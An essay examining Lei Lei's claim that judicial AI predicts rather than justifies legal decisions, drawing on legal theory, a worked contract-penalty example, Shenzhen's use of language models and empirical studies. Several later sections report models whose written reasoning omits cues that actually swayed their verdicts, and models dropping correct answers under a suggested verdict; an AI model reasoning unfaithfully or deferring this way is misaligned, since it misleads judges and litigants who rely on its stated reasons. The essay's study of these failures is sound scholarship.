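# Lei Lei on whether artificial intelligence can reason about law

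## Lei Lei's claim and what it means to justify a legal decision

Lei Lei (雷磊) is a legal theorist who holds the Qian Duansheng Chair at China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. Lei studies legal methodology, the accepted methods lawyers use to interpret statutes, fill gaps in them and correct them. Much of this work builds on German theory.

Chinese courts are adopting judicial AI as a matter of official policy. Judicial AI is software, including large language models, that helps to decide cases or drafts judgments. In its *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022), a set of opinions on regulating and strengthening the use of AI in the courts, the Supreme People's Court called for a reasonably complete system of judicial AI by 2025. By 2030, the courts are to have high-level AI support at every stage of the process, with much less routine work for judges. If such software can produce a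 text that reads like a judgment, it is fair to ask what legal methodology is still for.

Lei (2025) took up that question in *Is There Still Room for the Application of Legal Methodology*, published in the law journal *The Jurist* in November 2025. Lei describes judicial AI as using statistical regularities in past judgments to predict, or generate, new data. Because this description includes generating data, it covers large language models as well as older programs that output only a likely result, and on this account a drafted judgment and a percentage come from the same kind of process. Lei then argues that processing the information in judgments is not the same as judging, "nor is the calculation equivalent to reasoning or argumentation".

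The rest of the argument has two halves, which the English abstract labels "desirability" and "feasibility". The Chinese original, *司法人工智能时代仍有法学方法论的运用空间吗?*, uses 应然 and 实然, the usual terms for what ought to be and what is. Lei claims under "is" that algorithms cannot properly find facts, interpret creatively or fill gaps. These claims about capability need their own evidence. Lei also claims, under "ought", that legal methodology should keep its place as long as people continue to treat adjudication as an activity of giving reasons.

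If this second claim is right, it holds however good the software becomes, even if a program predicts every judgment correctly. But the claim depends on a condition, introduced by "as long as", and someone who thinks that courts exist to govern society effectively can reject it. Lei (2026) returned to this dispute two months later in *数字司法的方法论立场*.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) took the same view a year before Lei in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. The paper argues that even a system that accurately predicted how a good human judge would decide would only be following correlations, for instance among patterns of syntax in legal texts. It concludes that an AI judge is therefore undesirable in concept, whatever computer science achieves.

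### Discovery and justification

The usual explanation of why accuracy might not be enough starts from a distinction in the philosophy of science. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery from the context of justification. Psychology studies how a scientist came upon a hypothesis, while the theory of knowledge deals with how well the evidence supports it. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream. Chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves, and the daydream is not evidence for or against it.

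Richard Wasserstrom applied the distinction between discovery and justification to law in *The Judicial Decision* (1961). American legal realists had pointed out that judges often start from a hunch and look for the rule afterwards, and Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge, had admitted in 1929 that he did this himself. Wasserstrom replied that this describes only discovery. Discovery is the process by which a judge or a machine arrives at a decision, while justification is the set of reasons that show the decision is legally right, however the judge or machine reached it.

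Lei was already using this distinction as a doctoral student. *法律推理基本形式的结构分析* (Lei, 2009), a structural analysis of the basic forms of legal reasoning, cites Wasserstrom for it and adds that a normative theory of legal reasoning is concerned only with justification. *反思司法裁判中的后果考量* (Lei, 2019), an article on how far courts may weigh social consequences, again treats law-finding and legal justification as separate levels. In the abstract of the 2025 article, Lei writes about giving reasons but does not name the distinction. Assigning prediction to discovery and reason-giving to justification is therefore a reconstruction, though the earlier work suggests it.

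Lei's critics can also base their best objection on the distinction, since good reasons may still support a decision that a machine reached by statistics.

### Regularities and reasons

"Courts usually reduce such penalties" is an empirical statement, which anyone with access to the judgments can check by counting. Counting does not settle the normative statement "This court ought to reduce this penalty", since every one of those courts may have misread the statute. The normative statement can also be true of a case unlike any before it.

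Lei illustrated this distinction in 2009 with an example from robbery. Suppose that the law treats robbery by dangerous means as aggravated, and that someone who studies aggravated robberies notices that the robbers acted for economic reasons. It would be absurd to conclude that every robbery for economic reasons is aggravated, however often the two occur together, because the motive, unlike the dangerous means, is not a legal reason for the heavier category. Lei therefore holds that we can generalise from a fact in legal cases only if it is the legal reason for the outcome, not merely regularly connected with it.

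A footnote to that passage is relevant to machine learning, although Lei wrote it long before large language models. Lei writes there that if a fact is a reason for a result, one case is in theory enough to justify the generalisation, and further cases only confirm it more strongly. If so, ten thousand judgments strengthen the evidence for a pattern a predictor has found, but they do not make that pattern a reason for the result.

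Lei also borrows the philosopher Robert Audi's distinction between explanatory, motivational and normative reasons. People wear clothes because it is cold (an explanatory reason) and to keep warm (a motivational reason). They wear formal dress in certain restaurants because a rule requires it, and only this reason is normative. A predictor might at best supply an explanatory reason.

A norm can still turn a regularity into a reason. Lei lists a principle against departing from established practice without special cause among those that lend weight to legal rules. A court that accepts this principle may use "courts usually reduce" as a premise. The count of judgments then supplies a fact, but the principle justifies the decision, and someone has to defend that principle.

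One can also describe norms without taking a stand on them. In *法理论*, a 2020 article on the history and character of legal theory, Lei calls the field a normative discipline because it studies what ought to be rather than bare empirical facts. Lei adds that norms are the field's object of study, and the theorist need not endorse them. A program that correctly reports the content of a statute would be doing something similar, which is more than predicting how courts behave but less than deciding a case.

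### Internal and external justification

Justification itself has two parts. The Polish legal theorist Jerzy Wróblewski separated them, and the German theorist Robert Alexy, as Niu and Xiong (2024), in *中国法律论证学的语用转向*, recount in their history of argumentation theory in China, took the division over and put it into modern logic:

- (∀x)(Tx → ORx)
- Ta
- therefore ORa

The first line is a legal rule: for every case x, if x meets the conditions T, then the consequence R ought (O) to follow. The second line states that the present case, a, meets those conditions, and the third concludes that R ought to follow in a. Internal justification shows that the decision follows in this way from a stated rule and stated facts. External justification supports the rule, its interpretation and the findings of fact. An argument from a repealed statute can have a sound internal justification but lack an external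 one, because the rule is no longer law.

A three-line argument is seldom enough to justify a legal decision. Lei discusses a well-known German case in which a robber used hydrochloric acid, and the rule made robbery with a weapon an aggravated form of the crime. The result follows only if someone adds that the acid is a weapon. Lei does not allow a court to omit this step, because that leaves a gap in the argument. Lei also does not allow a court to restate the rule as "robbery with hydrochloric acid is aggravated", because the court would then be replacing the statute, without saying so, with a rule made for the case.

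The full scheme still starts from the statute but adds rules for the use of words. These rules lead from the statutory term, through as many intermediate terms as necessary, to a description that plainly fits the facts. Other people can then check the reasoning because they can see and challenge each step.

Alexy had worked this out in detail for the conditions of a rule. Lei extended it to the rule's consequence, which can be just as vague. For example, if vehicles may not enter a park, it may be unclear whether parking on disused ground inside the park counts as entering.

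A court must also do more than find one valid argument. Lei describes legal argument as a dialogue in stages. The participants construct their arguments and set them against each other. The court then weighs the arguments, restates the winning one as a rule for the case, and derives the result from that rule. Lei concedes that this procedure does not guarantee a single right answer and that the court often still has to simply decide, though within rational limits.

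Lawyers have applied this framework to machines before. In *第二波人工智慧知識學習與生產對法學的挑戰* (2020), Wen-Tsong Chiou (邱文聰) of Academia Sinica in Taipei identified at least three ways machine learning could challenge law. It could create new facts that supposedly matter to external justification, imitate normative argument, and imitate the discretion judges exercise over legal consequences. Chiou also warned that a system trained on human practice may inherit its habits and errors.

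### A penalty of 180,000 yuan

A case invented for this report shows the difference. A supplier delivers late. The contract sets a penalty of 180,000 yuan for late delivery, and the buyer's loss is 100,000 yuan. The buyer claims the full penalty, and the supplier asks the court to reduce it. A program trained on past judgments returns "reduced, probability 0.87".

If the program is well calibrated, about 87 in every 100 cases with that score end in a reduction. That figure would be useful to a lawyer advising on a settlement, but it is still an empirical statement about courts.

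A court that reduces the penalty owes the buyer something else. Under Article 585 of China's Civil Code, where an agreed penalty is excessively higher than the loss, a court or arbitral institution may appropriately reduce it at a party's request. "Excessively" raises the same difficulty as "weapon" did. The Supreme People's Court supplied a rule for the use of the word in Article 65 of its 2023 interpretation of the Code's general provisions on contracts: a court may generally treat a penalty as excessive if it exceeds the loss by more than 30 per cent. With a loss of 100,000 yuan the line lies at 130,000. The internal justification then runs as follows:

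1. If a penalty is excessively higher than the loss and a party asks for a reduction, the court may appropriately reduce it.
2. A penalty more than 30 per cent above the loss is generally excessive.
3. This penalty is 180,000 yuan and the loss is 100,000, so the penalty is 80 per cent above the loss.
4. Nothing about this case takes it outside the general rule.
5. The supplier has asked for a reduction.
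6. Therefore the court may appropriately reduce the penalty.

External justification requires defending the first five lines, and the buyer can attack most of them. The buyer can dispute the amount of the loss, because Article 584 of the Code includes the profit the buyer would have made from proper performance, within the limits of what the supplier could foresee. If the buyer proves another 50,000 yuan of lost profit, the loss rises to 150,000, the penalty is only 20 per cent above it, and the guideline no longer supports a reduction. The buyer can also dispute line 4. Under the same Article 65, a court will generally refuse to help a party that broke the contract in bad faith, so it matters whether the supplier was late because a factory flooded or because another customer offered more for the goods.

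Even if all five lines are secure, the conclusion only permits the court to reduce the penalty, whereas the normative statement was that this court *ought* to reduce it. The conclusion also leaves the amount open. The 30 per cent figure helps to decide when a penalty is excessive but does not require the court to cut it to 130,000 yuan. To go further, the court must start from the loss, consider matters such as the type of transaction, how far the parties performed and who was at fault, and weigh them by the principles of fairness and good faith. Lei's amendment to Alexy matters here because "appropriately reduce" is a consequence that needs as much unfolding as any condition, so a court that settles on 120,000 yuan must explain why it chose that amount.

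The predictor might well respond to the same changes. If its input included the lost profit or the bad faith, its estimate might drop from 0.87 to 0.2, and the new estimate could be just as accurate as the old one. But the buyer still could not tell from the number which premise had failed, and would find nothing in it to contest on appeal.

A large language model is a harder case, because it could print all six lines and add a paragraph on fairness. On Lei's account, it would still be generating text from regularities in old judgments. The claim must also hold for this output, where it is much less obvious than for a bare 0.87.

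## Does predicting a judgment fall short of justifying it?

Lei puts the argument in a few lines. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. Judicial AI works by prediction from past judgments.
2. A prediction reports a regularity, which is an empirical matter.
3. A judgment must give reasons why the outcome ought to follow.
4. Regularities alone do not yield an "ought".

Therefore, to predict a judgment is not to justify it.

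Premises 1 and 3 come from the abstract of Lei's 2025 article. Premises 2 and 4 are a reconstruction from Lei's earlier work, mainly the example of the robbers with economic motives. The argument works when a program outputs only a probability, because no "ought" follows from a probability alone, but a program that writes the whole judgment is a harder case for the argument.

### Does judicial AI only predict?

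Some legal software does not predict. Feng Mingkun (2025), in *法律人工智能的論證功能與模型建構*, an article on how to model legal argument, contrasts machine learning, which fits correlations to large amounts of data, with the symbolic approach, in which a computer makes logical deductions. A symbolic program that contained the rules on contract penalties would apply them without counting past judgments. Lei is not writing about such programs, and the argument does not apply to them.

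The systems that do learn from data also differ in what they produce. In *JudgeGPT*, Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) distinguish predictive AI, which looks for patterns in past cases, from generative AI, whereas Lei counts both as prediction. Brazil's courts use both kinds. At the Supreme Federal Court, a program called VICTOR flags appeals that may raise one of 28 established constitutional themes, and a civil servant makes the final determination. At the state court in Rio de Janeiro, a program called ASSIS drafts decisions from the case file and earlier case law.

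A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. If training stopped there, Lei would be roughly right, but developers now often add reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, each attempt receives a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, call language models that learn to solve reasoning tasks this way "reasoning models". Such a model has learned what earns a high score, which may differ from what past texts contain.

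How far this weakens premise 1 depends on where the score comes from. A program cannot check whether a penalty is "excessive" the way it can check a sum, so a developer of judicial AI might reward drafts that match the real judgment or that lawyers approve of. The model would then be learning to predict courts or lawyers after all.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks this is true of all data-driven AI. Such a system predicts what people will regard as right, and we speak metaphorically when we say that it decides something. One example is software that removes hate speech from social media. People are readier to say that a post contains hate speech than that it breaks a rule against hate speech, so a system trained on judgments of the second kind matches human moderators better. Ebrahimi Afrouzi regards that system as only a better predictor. This seems fair for moderation software, but it fits less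 well where the score does not depend on anyone's opinion, as with the sum. Premise 1 therefore describes much judicial AI fairly, but it is too strong as a claim about everything a language model does.

### What a drafted judgment is about

The word "prediction" can refer to a process or to a statement. The figure of 0.87 is a prediction in both senses, since a statistical process produced it and it states what courts are likely to do. If a language model writes, "This penalty is 80 per cent above the loss and is therefore excessive," a statistical process may have produced that sentence too, but the sentence is about a penalty and a rule. A lawyer would check whether it is correct by reading the Civil Code and the Supreme People's Court's interpretation, not by counting judgments.

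Similarly, a student may write a contract law essay by predicting what the examiner wants, but the essay's claims about contract law can still be right or wrong.

So we cannot infer what a system's output means from how the system was trained. Premise 1 is about the process and premise 2 is about the statement. The argument is valid only if "prediction" means the same in both, and for a drafted judgment it does not. One could answer that a machine means nothing by its sentences, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not argue this and is willing to assume that machines fully understand what they write.

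Premise 4 is still true, but it no longer counts against a model that has learned from past judgments. Those judgments contain rules and arguments as well as outcomes, so the model can print Article 585 and argue from it. The "ought" in its conclusion then comes from the article, as it would for a human judge. The regularities it learned explain why it printed the article, but they are not premises of the printed argument.

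### Judges who decide first

Premise 3 faces an older objection from some legal realists, who went further than Hutcheson's admission about hunches and held that the reasons in a judgment often rationalise the outcome rather than explain it. If they are right, Lei is asking machines for something that courts often do not provide.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal's four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas sympathy had swayed the judges. The experiment used one invented case and a 2024 model, so it does not show that machines are generally more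 faithful to law. But it makes it hard to assume that legal reasons influence human judges more than they influence software.

Premise 3, however, is about what a judgment must contain. China's Civil Procedure Law requires every judgment to give legal reasons, and judges who decide on sympathy are still bound by that duty, just as drivers who speed are still bound by the speed limit. Anyone who rejects the premise has to argue that courts should not give reasons, or should give them only so far as they help people accept the result. A functionalist might argue this. In the 2026 article, Lei accordingly treats the divide between data calculation and reason-giving as part of the wider dispute between functionalism and normativism.

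### Why the origin of an argument may not matter

Wasserstrom's answer to the realists, that a judge's hunch is only part of discovering a decision and not of justifying it, also applies to machines. If the hunch does not count against the argument the judge later writes, then the statistical origin of a machine's argument does not count against that argument either.

This is the most serious difficulty for Lei, because it relies on a distinction that Lei accepts. In the six-line argument about the contract penalty, whether line 2 is correct depends on Article 65, and whether line 3 is correct depends on the evidence of loss. Neither depends on who or what wrote the lines. A buyer who appealed on the ground that a language model had drafted the argument would not have identified a mistake in any line.

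Lei could reply that origin does matter, but then the realists' evidence would also count against human judgments, and many of them would be unjustified. If origin does not matter, a sound argument is still sound when a machine produces it. Either way, the contrast between calculation and reasoning is no longer enough to distinguish the machine from the judge.

The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh defends AI judges on roughly this basis. According to Ebrahimi Afrouzi, Volokh requires only that an AI judge give reasons that support its decision, not that it explain how it reached the decision. If the reasons are persuasive, Volokh sees little ground for preferring a human judge.

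The objection does not show that any particular machine-written argument is good. A fluent draft can rest on a repealed statute or a wrong figure, so someone still has to check it. The objection also concerns only arguments, but a court makes a decision as well as publishing an argument, and we may care how the two are connected.

### A court where judges decide and a model writes

That connection is already a practical question in Shenzhen. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied a court there that was using a language model systematically to write judicial opinions, arguably the first court in the world to do so. They describe three steps:

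1. The judge makes an initial decision.
2. The model generates reasoning based on that decision.
3. The judge revises the reasoning and issues the final judgment.

In Shenzhen, the judge decides the outcome, by whatever mixture of law and hunch, and the machine drafts the justification. One might have expected the machine to predict the outcome and the judge to supply the reasons. Liu and Li expect the Shenzhen pattern to last however good the technology becomes, because judges remain accountable for the result.

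If justification is independent of discovery, this arrangement is fine as long as the final reasons hold. But in practice the two are less separate than the theory suggests. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write" when the reasons they set out do not lead to the intended result, and they then change the result. Writing the justification therefore tests the hunch. A model that can write a competent justification for almost any outcome removes much of that test, unless the judge checks the reasoning again while revising.

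Liu and Li have a related worry that the process may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believed. Their experiment with real judges gave only mixed evidence for this, but HKU Bulletin (2025), the magazine of Liu's university, presented the possible reinforcement of bias as a finding.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a good model would object when a judge has decided wrongly. Four models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, evaluated items with known correct answers, with and without a cue that suggested a verdict. The cue led models to abandon some verdicts that they had got right without it. For the two Anthropic models, this happened more often when they had investigated for longer, perhaps because hard items both take longer and leave more room for a suggestion. Still, more investigation did not protect the models,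 and a judge's decision is a much stronger cue than most.

The volume of cases matters too. Zheng (2026) reported in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that the city's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, up 249 from the year before. That is about three cases every working day. The court's system now covers 85 procedures, and courts in dozens more Chinese cities are to adopt it. It is unclear how closely a judge can revise three sets of machine-written reasons a day.

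The court recognised part of the problem in May 2026, when it and three research institutions published guidelines on AI agents, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, which Liu helped to draft. The guidelines warn judges against simply ordering the system to "generate the judgment" and skipping the fact-finding and legal reasoning. The judge must explicitly decide which evidence to accept, what the facts are, how the law applies and what the result is. A judge who decided only the result and left the legal grounds to the model would not meet this standard.

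### Reasons as the basis of a decision

The Shenzhen guidelines assume that the reasons should be the judge's own, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi gives an argument for why this matters. Philosophers of knowledge distinguish between having good grounds for a belief and holding the belief because of those grounds. A detective may have ample evidence against a suspect but believe the suspect is guilty because of a horoscope. Ebrahimi Afrouzi in effect asks for the second kind of justification, requiring that a valid decision be based on the right sort of reasons rather than merely that such reasons exist.

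The paper makes the point with two imaginary judges. One is a Martian physicist who can predict, from the positions of particles, exactly what a human judge would have written. The other is a "syntax monster", which does the same from patterns in earlier texts. Each orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks what the decision was based on, the Martian can only talk about particles and the monster about patterns. The judgment may also contain a page of excellent legal reasons, but they had nothing to do with the decision, so Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could laugh and walk away.

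Volokh would say that Tom should pay, because the reasons are good whoever found them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's best answer is that in many cases the law does not determine a single right result. Several outcomes could be justified afterwards, and one of them is right partly because it came from a process we can defend in advance. In the penalty case, a court could give respectable reasons for 120,000 yuan or for 130,000. If a model arrives at 120,000 because of a pattern and then writes respectable reasons, those reasons do not explain why the buyer gets 10,000 less. Lei concedes that legal argument does not guarantee a single right answer, and could adopt this reply. The reply is much weaker where the rule and the facts allow only one result.

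The argument also requires that the model's reasons played no part in its answer. Even a judge who mechanically applies a rule meets Ebrahimi Afrouzi's standard, because a rule is the right sort of reason. A model would then seem to meet it too if the rule it prints helps produce its answer. Ebrahimi Afrouzi denies that this is possible, arguing that everything such a model does is correlation.

But one could say something similar about human beings, whose reasoning depends on neurons that have no understanding of law. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that conscious reasoning cannot be reduced to brain processes, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to the activity of its circuits. Philosophers dispute this, and it is a large assumption for an argument that is supposed to assume nothing about how human brains work.

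### Do the printed reasons produce the answer?

Experiments can test part of this question. Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Chua and Evans inserted cues into questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test. When a cue influenced a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning described that influence. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described it 59 per cent of the time, while a DeepSeek model without reasoning training did so 7 per cent of the time. Training on reasoning tasks seems to have helped a great deal, but R1 still left out something that had influenced its answer in about four cases out of ten.

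In an experiment closer to judging, *The Silent Judge* (2025) had models choose the better of two texts and justify the choice. The researchers attached irrelevant labels, for instance dating one text to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped them. On a set of answers to everyday questions, swapping the dates shifted 30 per cent of GPT-4o's verdicts and 16 per cent of those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash towards the text with the newer date. The justifications rarely mentioned the labels and instead praised the content. The equivalent in court would be a judgment that discusses only the loss and the statute when the supplier's home town had changed the outcome.

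These models are old, and their successors may well do better. Planted cues are also an artificial test, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. For example, it asked models contradictory questions and checked whether they gave the same answer to both, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did this less than others, but they were still not entirely faithful.

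Written reasoning can still improve a model's verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) padded the worse of two answers with extra words to see whether a model would change its verdict. The model was more consistent when it reasoned first, scoring 83.48 compared with 73.86 when it did not. Reasoning also tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, according to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). The same review cites evidence that models sometimes keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. In law, a model may need its reasoning to work out a complicated calculation of damages, but may settle a routine late-delivery case well before it stops reasoning.

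So the right conclusion is about particular outputs, which can be tested. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test in which one changes the factor that the model's reasoning treats as decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose a model reduces the penalty and writes that the flood at the supplier's factory was decisive because it ruled out bad faith. A tester replaces the flood with a customer who offered more for the goods. If the model still reduces the penalty, the flood was not decisive in the way the model wrote. Developers can also use such tests in training to make the reasoning more faithful.

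### The same test for human judges

Human judges would not always pass either. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who ran the original war crimes experiment, reported in 2016 that the defendant's personal characteristics had affected the outcome, but the judges' written reasons dealt with precedent and policy and did not mention those characteristics. *The Silent Judge* found something very similar in language models.

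Chinese law may widen the gap between predicting a judgment and justifying it. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) explain in *Precedent and Chinese Judges* that judges in China are not allowed to cite prior decisions as the basis for their judgments. A judge persuaded by an earlier judgment must therefore give a different basis in the written decision, even if the earlier judgment settled the matter.

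Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that this objection proves too much. If human judges' stated reasons are not their real ones, that discredits human judgments without improving those of machines. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds that we only suspect this of human judges, whereas we know it of AI. The first point is fair, but the second is doubtful now that, in experiments, models' stated reasoning sometimes affects their answers and sometimes does not, much as with judges. Unfaithful reasoning is a good reason to distrust a particular system, but it does not separate all machines from all judges.

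The practical differences between judges and models do not all favour the judge. A tester can run a model on a thousand versions of the same case, which would be impractical with a judge. But a judge's unspoken sympathies affect only that judge's cases, while an influence that a model's reasoning does not mention can push the courts of dozens of cities in the same direction if they all use the same model.

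## Can algorithms find facts, interpret statutes and fill gaps?

The claims in Lei's 2025 article about what algorithms can do could turn out to be false, unlike the claim of principle. Lei writes that algorithms cannot properly construct the facts of a case from the evidence, replace creative interpretation of statutes, or carry out "real gap-filling and legal amendments". "Amendments" translates 修正, which here means correction by a court rather than new legislation.

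A court finds facts when it decides from emails, weather records and testimony whether a flood stopped the factory in the late-delivery case. A court interprets a statute when it decides that hydrochloric acid counts as a weapon.

Gap-filling means deciding a case for which the law should have a rule but has none. Germany's Civil Code of 1900 dealt with sellers who delivered late or could not deliver at all. It had no general rule for a seller who delivered on time but caused harm, for instance by supplying horse feed that contained poisonous seeds. The lawyer Hermann Staub pointed out the gap in 1902, and the courts filled it by analogy with the rules on delay and impossibility.

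Correction goes further, because the court departs from a rule whose words cover the case. If a statute bans dogs from restaurants, a court might still allow a guide dog, reasoning that the legislature never meant to keep blind people out.

### Building facts from evidence

Lei doubts machines as fact-finders because they have a limited grasp of reality and poorly handle matters that call for evaluation. The Chinese phrase for the first reason, 现实认知能力限制, can also mean machines' practical limits, which would leave room for progress. Yang, in *On Legal Reasoning Dilemmas of Digital Justice & Its Legal Response*, similarly claims that the legal construction of facts cannot be turned into data.

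Li Zheng (2020), in *人工智能与事实认定*, had already explained the worry in detail. A judge sees a bloody knife and knows what it might mean, but a computer has to receive the knife as data. One could give each piece of evidence a probability and combine the probabilities by Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is:

odds of guilt after the evidence = odds before it × P(evidence if guilty) / P(evidence if innocent)

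Suppose the odds of guilt are 1 to 4, and the knife is 20 times as likely to turn up if the defendant is guilty. Finding the knife raises the odds to 5 to 1, a probability of about 83 per cent. The arithmetic is easy, but estimating the figure of 20 requires knowing how innocent people come to own bloody knives. Li added that a machine may learn that quarrels and killings go together without understanding the anger that connects them. That objection was stronger in 2020 than it is now, since language models have at least been trained on a great deal of text about anger.

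They may still rely on the wrong generalisation. *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the case of Edith Thompson, whose younger lover killed her husband in London in 1922. Someone who believes that older people tend to dominate may conclude that Thompson encouraged the murder, while someone who believes that women seldom dominate may conclude from the same evidence that she did not. The dataset breaks 453 Chinese cases into 14,578 pieces of evidence, 2,627 facts to prove and 16,414 generalisations of this kind, so the cases involve more background assumptions than evidence. However, the input is a written description of each case, so somebody has already decided what was worth recording.

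Models and people seem to apply different assumptions to the same evidence. The psychologist Pekka Santtila's team asked models including GPT-4o to act as jurors in sexual assault cases, as NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes. In the resulting paper, *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, the models returned guilty verdicts 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for human jurors. The models also rated guilt as more likely when the complainant had reported the assault sooner, which made little difference to the humans. A model can disagree with human jurors without being wrong, but a court would want to know why the delay mattered.

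The best recent evidence against Lei is *JusticeAxis* (2026), for which Tu, Zhang and colleagues collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, with audio, images and text. Lawyers wrote three judgments for each case: the one the court gave, one that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and one that relied on unsupported legal grounds. On the 128 cases used for evaluation, GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's own judgment 93.75 per cent of the time. It named the exact charge in 89 per cent of cases and the exact sentence in 85 per cent.

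These results make it hard to claim flatly that algorithms cannot get from evidence to a plausible view of the facts. But the benchmark compares outcomes, so a model could get the charge right from a mistaken view of what happened. The models also received candidate statutes, comparable precedents and a background to the case. They had no witness to question, whereas a judge who gets a vague answer from the factory manager can ask again.

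One result supports Li's worry about turning evidence into data. When Tu and colleagues replaced the audio with a written description, the average score of their own system, built on a smaller model, fell by 24 points. The description left out much of what the system needed from the recording.

### Evaluation and strict rule-following

Lei's other ground concerns questions such as how serious an injury is or how much punishment an offender deserves. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models with judges on sentencing, using the judges' average sentence as the benchmark because nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model's sentences deviated less from that average than the judges' own sentences did.

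This supports the models less than it seems to. If five judges give sentences of two, three, four, five and six years, their average is four, and they deviate from it by 1.2 years on average. A program given only the usual sentence for such cases will output four years and be closer to the average than four of the five judges. Using it would make sentencing more consistent, which defendants may reasonably want, but its closeness to the average does not show that this defendant deserves four years.

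In their war crimes experiment, Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had in the same experiment, while judges had not. Prompting the model to act more like a human judge did not work. The sample of judges was small, with only about eight for each version of the case.

In a follow-up, participants had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident connected with more than one state. Some worked under a fixed rule and others under a more flexible standard. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors of fact or law, whereas the models made no such errors. An "error" here means a departure from the answer the law appears to require. Under the flexible standard, some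 of the judges may have been using the discretion it gave them.

These experiments make it hard to argue that models cannot apply a stated rule to stated facts, as internal justification requires. They test external justification much less. Rapoport, a law professor writing with a federal judge, notes that both sides in the war crimes experiment received the same packet, with the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. Neither side had to work out what had happened or find the relevant law. Posner, who asked the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?", does not treat strictness as a clear advantage.

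A Chinese case shows why one might hesitate. In 2007 a court in Guangzhou sentenced Xu Ting to life imprisonment for taking about 175,000 yuan from a faulty cash machine, because the Criminal Law then punished large thefts from financial institutions that severely. After a public outcry, the court retried the case and reduced the sentence to five years, under a provision that allows exceptions with the approval of the Supreme People's Court. Few people would call the first judgment the better one, although it followed the ordinary rule more strictly.

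Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied how models handle the tension between law and justice. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while the humans balanced the two.

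This is the best evidence for Lei's claim about correction. A court that admits the guide dog still treats the ban as binding and departs from its wording only as far as the ban's purpose requires. A model that switches between following a rule and failing to apply it isn't making that kind of limited exception. Still, the models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and their rigidity may come from training that developers could change.

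Newer models make fewer errors, but those errors still tend toward rigidity. GPT-5.6 missed the court's judgment in only eight of the 128 JusticeAxis cases, and in seven of those its answer was closest to the rigid judgment. Smaller open-weight models erred in the opposite direction. Qwen3.8-27B missed 58 cases, and in 39 of them its answer was closest to the judgment with unsupported grounds. Statistical learning therefore does not always produce rigid models.

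Katz and Zamir also found that models became somewhat less formalist when asked to predict what judges would decide instead of deciding for themselves. This counts against the view that models only ever predict judges, because asking for a prediction changed their answers. Posner's explanation is that models learn the "official story" in judicial opinions, which leaves out much of what influences judges' decisions. On that account, models imitate how judges write more than how they decide.

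### New arguments in mathematics and law

Creative interpretation and gap-filling seem to require an argument that no earlier judgment contains. Lei does not explain in the abstract why algorithms cannot produce one, but an obvious reason would be that a system trained on past texts can only rearrange their contents.

A result in mathematics shows that this reason is wrong and that statistical learning can lead to arguments nobody had made before. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, describes how GPT-5.5 Pro solved a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Aaronson calls it one of the central open problems of discrete geometry. It had been unsolved for about eighty years, so the model had no published solution to copy.

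Mathematicians can also check such arguments by writing the proof in a formal language for Lean, a program that verifies each step from the axioms. A system can then try thousands of ideas and discard the ones that fail. Readers can rely on a verified proof even if they don't trust the system that produced it.

Law has nothing equivalent. To fill a gap by analogy, a court must show that the law has no rule for the case, that the omission is an oversight, and that the case resembles a regulated one in the respects that matter. Software can search the statutes for a rule, but competent lawyers disagree about whether an omission was deliberate and which resemblances matter.

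Translating the law into logic moves disagreement about its meaning into the translation. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) had nine language models each translate ten provisions of EU law into formal logic, and used a logic solver to find cases on which the versions gave different results. The models split about evenly on whether Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement. Legal commentators also disagree on this. The solver can prove what follows from each version, but not which version correctly states the law.

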